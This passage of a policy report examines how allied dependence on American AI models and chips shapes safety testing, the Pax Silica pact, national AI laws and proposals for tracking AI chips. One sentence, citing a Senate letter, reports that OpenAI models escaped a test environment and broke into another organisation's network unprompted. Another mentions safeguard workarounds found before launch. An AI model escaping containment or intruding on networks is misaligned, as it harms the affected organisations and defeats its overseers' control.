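Ministers have been more careful. The government didn't criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, and a spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the company. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that, at the time of the October reversal, Britain was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation. But in December the business secretary rejected mandatory testing at home, partly because Britain might lose access to foreign technology. Fear of being cut off therefore seems to have affected what Britain requires of developers more than what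 its testers say about them.

A candid finding doesn't necessarily stop a release. In the Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had launched anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but didn't directly address the peer's account. If the peer was right, the main limit on the institute was its lack of power to delay the launch.

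### Guaranteed access between governments

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate guaranteed access with one another, because a commercial contract can't protect a customer from a government order. They also want countries to run frontier AI locally where they can and to add loss of access to their national risk registers. They argue that open models are an incomplete fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home, and if it asked allies to do the same, it would control their alternative as well as their main supply.

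A guarantee of access for safety testing could be much narrower than a general right to use American models. The US government could still test models first but promise to finish within a fixed time, leaving an allied institute, for example, ten days to test before launch. It could still suspend the arrangement in an emergency if it gave the other government its reasons. Requiring the ally to meet agreed security standards would answer the strongest American objection.

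Participation under the executive order is voluntary, so the developers would also have to agree, or Congress would have to require them to take part. A written promise might not hold. An act of Congress backed the American nuclear fuel assurances of 1978, and they still largely failed to materialise. Britain would have little to withhold if Washington broke its word, although a group of middle powers might have more.

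The best incentive for the United States to keep such a promise is probably that allies would otherwise build their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the possibility of Washington denying others the GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Allies are already investing in sovereign AI for similar reasons. But Galileo was very expensive, the threat might never have materialised, and a frontier model would need replacing much more often than a satellite.

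### Powers to compel testing

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The peer who raised the Fable 5 findings wanted to go further by letting the British institute delay or block a dangerous model's launch in the United Kingdom.

Such a law would work best against a developer that wanted to sell in Britain and simply preferred not to be tested. The government could forbid the sale until the institute had finished testing. The developer might skip the small British market, but it would more likely comply if the test was quick and other countries accepted the results.

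A British law that could only forbid launches in Britain would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. A law covering all of a company's models, wherever it sells them, would apply more widely. But if the White House had asked the company not to share a model with Britain, the company would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, as Dresser France did over the Siberian pipeline. It would probably have obeyed the American government, which can shut down its products worldwide. Britain could compel a reluctant developer to cooperate, but it would still need American consent for the models that Washington considers most dangerous.

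## Does dependence make common safety standards easier or harder to agree?

A common safety standard would require several governments to accept the same duties, which goes further than consenting to testing. All six except Taiwan have signed Pax Silica, the main supply-chain pact, but it contains no such duties. The safety rules the six share come mostly from laws they wrote separately.

### What Pax Silica's members promised

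The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts seven original signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the original declaration. Its signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but they don't define "trustworthy", promise to test anything, or make commitments about how developers build or release models. Frontier models appear only in a list of industries where the governments encourage partnerships. The passages on security are longer and concern keeping sensitive technology and infrastructure away from "countries or entities of concern", which in practice means China. The governments also intend to coordinate how they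 enforce their existing technology controls.

The signatories did say they would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack of technological advancements" in AI. Six months later, the American order of 12 June cut Britain, Japan and South Korea off from Anthropic's newest models. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative said while the order was in force that technological dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. A promise to endeavour allows a cut-off, and a safety promise in the same words would be just as easy to set aside.

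In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make cross-border investment easier. They set no tests, risk thresholds or duties to report accidents. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That summary fairly reflects its spirit, but the signatories express only support, aims and intentions, so a government could pass a demanding safety law without breaching the statement.

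Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Safety is most likely to come up in the last of these. But *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes the declaration's main concern as the transfer of key technologies to hostile actors. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign it.

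### How the Netherlands and the EU joined

The Netherlands attended the Pax Silica launch in December but did not sign until 24 June 2026, although some early reports listed it among the December signatories. It signed during the trip to Washington on which Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives the official reasons as economic security, finance for AI, high-tech jobs and the country's position in the chip industry.

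The EU took longer to decide. *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France was the loudest critic and called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. France and several other governments asked whether joining could limit the EU's freedom to regulate. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour and wanted the EU to deal with Washington as a bloc. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own, which put pressure on the rest.

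The European Commission persuaded the doubters by getting the United States to confirm that the Pax Silica declaration was not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes the Commission's assurance that cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union". The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. It signed the declaration for the EU in late June, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

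The EU therefore protected its right to write AI rules but didn't try to bring those rules into the pact, and it wanted chips in return.

The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* that Lithuania's government published has milder wording than the original. It describes the dependencies that signatories want to reduce as "excessive" instead of "coercive", and it omits the references to President Trump and to countries of concern. It isn't clear which version the Netherlands and the EU signed. Washington was evidently willing to change the text to attract members, but the sentences on trustworthy systems and frontier models are identical in both versions.

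Taiwan attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest. The trade publication Bits&Chips presumed that China's claim to the island kept it from joining officially. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan alongside the members, but The National's list of members in June doesn't include it. If Pax Silica adopted a safety standard, Taiwan might have no vote on it, even though it makes most of the world's AI processors.

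### The American case for opportunity first

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said in June that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He regards innovation and private enterprise as the surest way to spread prosperity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, prefers to update each sector's existing rules, so a medical regulator would handle medical AI. Kratsios has cited Vice President Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vance tried to move the international conversation "from safety to opportunity", as MeriTalk reported.

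If allied rules make American models slow to arrive or expensive to use, other countries may turn to Chinese open models. Bean thinks that many countries could choose less secure AI if Pax Silica doesn't offer them clear benefits. China has launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 38 members by late summer, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

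The administration is still concerned about danger. Helberg said that it sees danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", and that it had been very careful about releasing the most advanced models for that reason. An ally that wanted a common standard could start with those threats. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network without instructions to do so, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Rules on reporting such incidents would fit even a view of safety limited to cyber security.

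The administration has itself weakened the strategic argument by making American models less dependable. The senators who wrote that letter argue that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, told a panel that growing calls for AI sovereignty would probably have the same effect. The June order took a leading American model away from customers worldwide, which no ally's safety law has done.

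### The technology deals of 2025

The United States signed technology agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in late October. All three give the national testing institutes nearly the same task, which is to work with CAISI on standards, best practice in measuring AI models, and understanding what the most advanced models can do. None requires a developer to hand over a model or act on a test result.

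The safety clauses are a small part of each document. The British agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, also covers AI exports, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time. The deal would take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement from May 2025, so a disagreement about food could delay cooperation on AI.

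In December 2025 Washington suspended the deal, and press reports attributed this to American frustration with British food-safety rules and digital regulation. The AI Security Institute's work was not among the reported complaints. Whatever has happened to the deal since, the two governments' institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They had their own agreement from 2024, which didn't depend on trade talks.

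Including safety in a trade deal can attract senior politicians who would not attend a meeting about measurement, but it also exposes the safety work to disputes over other parts of the deal. The British case suggests that a separate agreement between institutes is more durable, even if ministers give it less attention.

### The rules at home

The governments that signed these deals have very different laws. The EU AI Act applies directly in the Netherlands. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to test those models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply.

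South Korea's framework act took effect in January 2026, with a threshold ten times higher. Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and guidance. Britain has no general AI law. The United States has no federal safety law for frontier models either, only the voluntary review that President Trump's June order created. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the review's standards were opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). California, where several leading developers are based, does have a binding law.

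| | Must developers assess serious risks? | Must they report incidents? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands (EU)** | Yes, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **South Korea** | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | They must monitor and respond to incidents, and report on their safety measures | 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines in at least the first year |
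| **Japan** | Guidance only | No general duty, but the government can investigate harm | None |
| **United Kingdom** | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| **United States (federal)** | Voluntary review before release | No general duty | None |
| **California** | Yes, for large developers above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |

Taiwan passed a basic law on AI in December 2025, but it mainly sets principles for the government to follow.

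The binding laws overlap most on risk assessment. A developer that has examined whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon can use much of the same work to comply with EU, Korean and Californian law. But the laws set different thresholds for training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the EU threshold but half the Korean and Californian one, so only the EU would require the assessment.

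Incident reporting has a similar problem. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet. Under the EU code, the developer should send a first report within five days. California counts the theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident before they could agree on a deadline.

These differences look negotiable. In its voluntary Hiroshima code of 2023, the G7 already asked developers to assess risks throughout a model's life and to share information about incidents. The United States, Britain and Japan backed the code as G7 members, the Netherlands through the EU, and South Korea as part of a wider group of supporters. A first common standard could therefore be modest, with one definition of a serious incident, one reporting form and one deadline.

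OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU code, but Meta refused. The three signed because they want to sell in Europe, not because of the supply of lithography machines. The EU's market probably gives the Dutch more influence over how American developers assess risk than ASML ever has. That influence doesn't extend to models the developers don't offer in Europe, which may include the most dangerous ones.

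### Could a supply-chain pact carry safety rules later?

Supporters of supply-chain pacts can argue that officials who meet regularly about chips will learn to trust one another and can add safety to the agenda when they are ready. Helberg has encouraged this hope by calling Pax Silica "a two-way street" and saying it would pursue broad policy discussions alongside practical projects (ProKerala, *AI security*, 2026). An innovation-policy group could discuss incident reporting without a new treaty.

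So far there is little evidence that Pax Silica has made common safety standards easier to agree. Its best-known projects are a system for checking cargo in Panama and a manufacturing course with Stanford University. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by the summer. A year is a short time in diplomacy, and technical cooperation could still lead to more. But the members could have used the San Francisco Declaration to set up a safety group, and none of the five groups is called that.

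Governments have also made more progress on safety in forums unrelated to supply chains. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. All of the six except Taiwan took part. The network of testing institutes began that November. In June 2026, G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and asked financial regulators and cyber-security experts to study frontier models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). These forums put safety on the agenda, but they have not produced a binding standard, and the Seoul thresholds still don't exist.

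Pax Silica could make a wider safety standard harder to agree. In August, Reuters described a draft American letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also join China's framework. Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both groups. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). It was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send it. A safety standard that left out China would not cover many of the open models that allies worry about, and members might hesitate to discuss a shared standard with Beijing if they thought they could lose their place.

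### Has Washington used dependence to weaken allied rules?

American officials have applied pressure. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. In August, President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. The threat to restrict exports used the supply chain directly, though Trump named no AI safety law. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that they could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if they eased their digital rules.

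Some allied rules have also been weakened or delayed. Five days before Lutnick made that offer, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. American pressure may well have played a part, but the Commission's stated reason was that the necessary technical standards weren't ready. The heads of ASML, Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

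The proposal also left in place the main duties for frontier models, the part of the law that matters most for AI safety. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, about two months late, but those duties began on schedule the next month despite the American letter. The record shows no retreat on them under this pressure.

South Korea's experience was similar. In a joint trade statement in November 2025, it promised that its digital rules, including those on online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers. Its AI framework act still took effect two months later. The government suspended fines for at least a year, but Korean start-ups had also asked for leniency.

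International statements have moved towards the American position. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris, while Japan was among the 61 countries that signed, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. A year later, the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi, favoured "industry-led voluntary measures". India hosted that summit and had its own reasons to want light rules, so the change in language isn't proof of American influence. Britain's refusal in Paris doesn't show that Washington asked for it either, since British officials said the text was too vague on global governance and neglected national security.

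Britain nevertheless provides the best evidence that dependence weakens rules. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill to align with the Trump administration. When the business secretary rejected mandatory testing in December 2026, he openly gave the possible loss of foreign technology as a reason. The United States did not publicly demand in either case that Britain drop the law. The ministers seem to have acted on what they expected Washington to do. A written American promise not to retaliate against safety rules might change that expectation. The EU asked for a similar promise before it joined Pax Silica, which Britain had signed six months earlier.

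## Does a concentrated chip supply chain make joint compute governance easier?

If dependence among allies makes any safety agreement easier, it should be one on compute governance, which applies to chips. Companies in the six make nearly all the advanced chips outside China, but the hardware suppliers mostly don't make the models that safety tests and standards apply to.

### The argument from concentration

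Developers need thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model, and nearly all of them pass through the same few companies. A government that wants to know who could train such a model can therefore start at the factories and follow the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would work better than looking for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, which could make the search harder.

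Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply of chips with that of nuclear goods. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Those chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement on chips would need only those five governments. It also would not affect most of the chip industry, because only about one in 400,000 chips is among the best AI chips.

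Buyers couldn't easily escape a joint compute governance agreement by stockpiling chips. Belfield points out that new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a developer at the frontier has to keep buying from the same suppliers.

### Following a batch of chips

Suppose Nvidia orders 10,000 processors for a data centre in England. Each processor, like Nvidia's B200, has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A server maker builds the processors into 1,250 servers, with eight in each, and a cloud company installs the servers and rents them out.

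| Step | Who holds the record | What it shows | Who could demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic dies** | TSMC | 20,000 working dies for Nvidia | Taiwan; the United States, through its export rules |
| **Memory** | SK Hynix | 80,000 stacks sent for packaging | South Korea; the United States, through its export rules |
| **Packaging** | TSMC | 10,000 finished processors and any spoiled parts | Taiwan; the United States, through its export rules |
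| **Sale** | Nvidia | Serial numbers and the buyer | The United States |
| **Server assembly** | The server maker | Which processors went into which server, and where it went | The country of assembly; the company's home government |
| **Installation** | The cloud company | Which servers are in the English data centre | The United Kingdom; the company's home government |
| **Use** | The cloud company | Who rents the processors, and for how long | The United Kingdom; the company's home government |

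The factory records are easy to check against one another. If SK Hynix reported sending 88,000 stacks for this order and TSMC reported only 10,000 finished processors, each using eight stacks, somebody would have to explain the missing 8,000 stacks, which are enough for 1,000 more processors. Spoiled parts might account for some of them. Nuclear inspectors make similar comparisons with uranium. The check gives South Korea a useful role in tracking processors that its companies neither design nor assemble.

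Chips become much harder to track after Nvidia sells them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company sells to computer companies that build its chips into their own systems. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also admitted he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

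A shared register would have to connect all these records. In Belfield's design, every advanced chip has a unique identity, and everyone who makes, sells or resells one reports the transfer. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors visit a random sample of sites and chips. They wouldn't need to see many chips. If 1% of the 10,000 processors in the English data centre had gone missing and the auditors looked for 300 at random, their chance of discovering a gap would be

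$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The governments would also have to agree on who could read the register. TSMC's records show what Nvidia, AMD and Google have each ordered, and none of these companies would want the others to see its orders. Governments could exchange totals and open individual records only when the totals didn't match.

Belfield thinks a basic register could work with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five are American and one is Taiwanese, so only two governments would have to take part. But the supply chain, though very concentrated in chip production, is much less so among the customers who use the chips. The list leaves out the server makers and smaller cloud companies, where much of the suspected smuggling happens. Adding them would bring in many more governments, including those of Malaysia and Singapore.

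### Cloud companies as reporting points

A chip can be where the register lists it and still be used remotely by someone who isn't allowed to buy it, and only the cloud company would know. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

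BIS, the American export-control office, issued a rule on such rentals that took effect on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that a data centre abroad now needs an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 on the measure American chip controls normally use. If the new rule uses the same measure, the limit is equivalent to

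$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

An H100 running at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 760 H100s would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU normally requires a developer to assess serious risks. So the limit still allows fairly large training runs.

For safety purposes, cloud companies would have to report every large customer, not just Chinese ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a similar measure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nvidia has reportedly started asking smaller cloud companies who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before allocating them any chips. Nvidia may soon know more than any allied government about who uses advanced AI chips.

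### Two proposals for chip agreements

Belfield's larger proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, and a new international AI agency would check that they did. Members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency hadn't certified. Belfield would phase this in over four stages, starting with the register, then adding audits, security features inside the chips, and finally the export ban. The process could take decades.

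Only the last phase makes access to chips depend on safety. Most of the six members would currently fail that test, because only the Netherlands, through the EU, and South Korea have binding national rules for frontier developers. If members applied the agreement strictly today, they would have to stop selling advanced chips to the United States, which designs them. The agreement would therefore require a much bigger change from the United States than from the Netherlands or South Korea.

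Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, want to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI much better than humans at all mental tasks until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban.

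The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be plausible candidates, and Britain a weaker one. Until the council admitted them, these governments would help track new chips and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment under rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

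*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip register, customer checks and quotas on how many chips factories may produce. The quotas would be the hardest part for suppliers to accept, because they would limit sales directly for TSMC and SK Hynix and indirectly for ASML.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the part of these proposals closest to becoming law. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back after two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away. A slow answer is less informative, because the delay may come from a busy network.

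Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown's CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

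On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), but it hasn't given a start date. The tool combines signal delays with server data and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), well under half the number Nvidia has promised to South Korea alone.

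The Chip Security Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, would make such checks compulsory. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism could be a location signal or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that unless inspections are random or come at very short notice, the people being inspected can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. The random audits in Belfield's design would be much harder to cheat.

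The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later suggests Foster was right, at least about the basic technology.

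On 3 December, Scott agreed to attach the bill, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the three measures needed from congressional leaders. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December.

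The Chip Security Act matters to allies because it would apply to them too. A British or Japanese data centre would have to prove to the US government, directly or through Nvidia, that its chips were still there. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the tracking features could give hackers a way into allied systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that Washington could safely approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. Allies that buy a lot of chips might well accept tracking in exchange for more exports.

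Allied governments would have more reason to worry about a switch that can turn chips off. When Foster first described his plans in 2025, he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. Belfield suggests that a chip could require regular electronic approval and slow down or stop without it. After the June cut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allies would be unlikely to give Washington that power over data centres on their own soil. Belfield also lists "multiparty control" among the possible features. If turning off a chip in Britain required both British and American approval, the switch could enforce a shared rule without giving the United States another way to cut off an ally.

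| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft agreement on superintelligence | American location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Regulate its developers; report chip sales | End large training runs; share control with China | Make exporters track chips |
| **Netherlands** | Keep advanced tools from countries outside the agreement | Restrict tool exports; open data centres to monitors | Accept tracking of American chips |
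| **Japan** | Regulate its developers; restrict tools and materials | Restrict exports of tools and materials; open data centres to monitors | Accept tracking of American chips |
| **South Korea** | Help track chips; refuse uncertified buyers | Help monitors follow new chips; open data centres | Accept tracking of American chips |
| **Taiwan** | Regulate its developers; report chip production | Let monitors follow every new AI chip; open data centres | Accept tracking of American chips |
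| **United Kingdom** | Regulate its developers; report large data centres | Open data centres to monitors | Accept tracking of American chips |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried to set terms for AI chips worldwide. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule sorted countries by how much the US government trusted them. Eighteen close partners, including the other five of the six, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries fell in between and were limited to about 50,000 leading chips each through 2027. Companies and governments could get more if they met American security standards or negotiated an agreement.

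The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain therefore got favourable terms without having to promise much. But the rule split the EU, whose 27 members share a single market. Ten were in the trusted group, while Poland, Portugal and 15 others were not. The European Commission objected that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits, and it still wanted an assurance on this when it prepared to join Pax Silica in 2026.

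The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have hurt relations with the countries outside the trusted group.

A series of narrower measures followed. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips. It then approved large sales to Gulf states through separate deals. The administration later decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, disregarding warnings from its own Justice Department, according to Senator Wyden's office. Park notes that further guidance in May 2026 clarified when exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China need a licence. The November rule on remote access then covered rented chips.

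The Diffusion Rule was the closest any government has come to offering chips worldwide in return for security commitments. The United States could write it alone because American companies design most AI chips, and it could drop the rule four months later for the same reason. No ally had negotiated the terms, so none could hold the United States to them. A company that had begun improving its data-centre security to qualify for more chips would have learned to wait the next time a government made such an offer.

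### What allied law allows

A joint agreement would rely on each government's powers over its own companies. All five allies can license exports of sensitive goods, but their laws cover less than American law does.

EU countries share a common control list under a 2021 regulation. Article 9 lets a member country control additional goods for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used it to control DUV machines. It didn't have to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, where decisions need the consent of every member, including Russia. Article 10 lets other EU countries require licences for goods on the Dutch list. EU controls on technical assistance are narrower and mainly cover work connected with weapons of mass destruction or military uses in embargoed countries. The Dutch government would therefore find it easier to block the export of a machine or spare part than to stop an engineer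 from repairing machines at a commercial factory.

In Japan, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government add goods to its export control list by order, without a new law, as it did with chipmaking tools in 2023. The act also covers technology transfers, including technical assistance, so Japan could probably restrict some servicing.

South Korea and Taiwan each license strategic goods, including some chips and chipmaking equipment, under their own Foreign Trade Acts. South Korea separately reviews exports of technologies it considers vital to the country, such as advanced memory processes. Britain has broad powers under its Export Control Act 2002 and added some semiconductor technologies to its export control list in 2024, but it makes few of the goods that matter.

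None of the five allies has anything like the American foreign direct product rule. Taiwan can block a processor's export to Malaysia, but it has little power over the processor's next owner once it arrives. The allies would need American law, or the cooperation of many more governments, to follow chips after the first sale. Export laws also give governments little control over chips that stay in the country. Most of the six governments would need new legislation to inspect data centres for safety or collect the names of large cloud customers.

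### Vetoes and profits

If a product has 30 manufacturers, an agreement can survive without one of them. If it has a single manufacturer, that company's government can bring down the whole agreement. Suppose five governments must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that they all agree is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Few rules need all five, so the problem is smaller than this makes it look. Controlling one chokepoint well may be enough to keep AI chips from a dangerous developer. A chip register could work without the Netherlands, since ASML never handles the finished chips. It would need Taiwan and the United States, and South Korea would be very useful.

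Taiwan's veto is weaker than that of the United States. If Taiwan refused to share TSMC's records, the United States could demand many of them under its export rules, but Taiwan would have no comparable way to get Nvidia's sales records or American cloud companies' customer lists if the United States refused. A concentrated supply chain reduces the number of governments that have to agree, but it leaves the decision largely to the United States, which the others can't overrule.

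The US government has actively used this position to keep chips from China. Its new rules on remote access and its planned location checks would give it much of the information that a safety agreement needs, but they do not require it to share that information with allies or to apply the rules to American developers.

Suppliers also have a financial reason to oppose an agreement, but its strength depends heavily on what the agreement would do. A chip register would require a chipmaker to do some paperwork and give up a little secrecy, while a production quota would reduce its sales. Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill of his. TSMC and SK Hynix would presumably fight just as hard against a limit on output. A dominant supplier can more easily accept checks on its customers, because customers who dislike them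 have few other places to go. Concentration therefore probably makes it easier to agree on tracking chips than on making fewer of them.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and efficiency

Smugglers can defeat a chip agreement without any government leaving it. BIS has very few people and little money to trace shipments through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers who report smuggling (Senator Warner's office (2026)). Small-scale smuggling matters less for safety than for sanctions. A few hundred stolen chips can run an existing model, but training a new frontier model takes thousands of working chips, a building and a large power supply. The greater danger is that chips from many small thefts end up in the same data centre, and a register that records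 every loss would help most against this.

Chinese production is a bigger gap. The SemiAnalysis estimate cited earlier is that Huawei could make about 300,000 Ascend processors in 2026, even with a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. No allied register would include them. The MIRI draft deals with this by making China one of the two leading members. Belfield would start without China and offer it access to advanced chips if it later met the same conditions. That offer gets less attractive as Chinese chips improve, so the allies would have more to offer Beijing now than in ten years.

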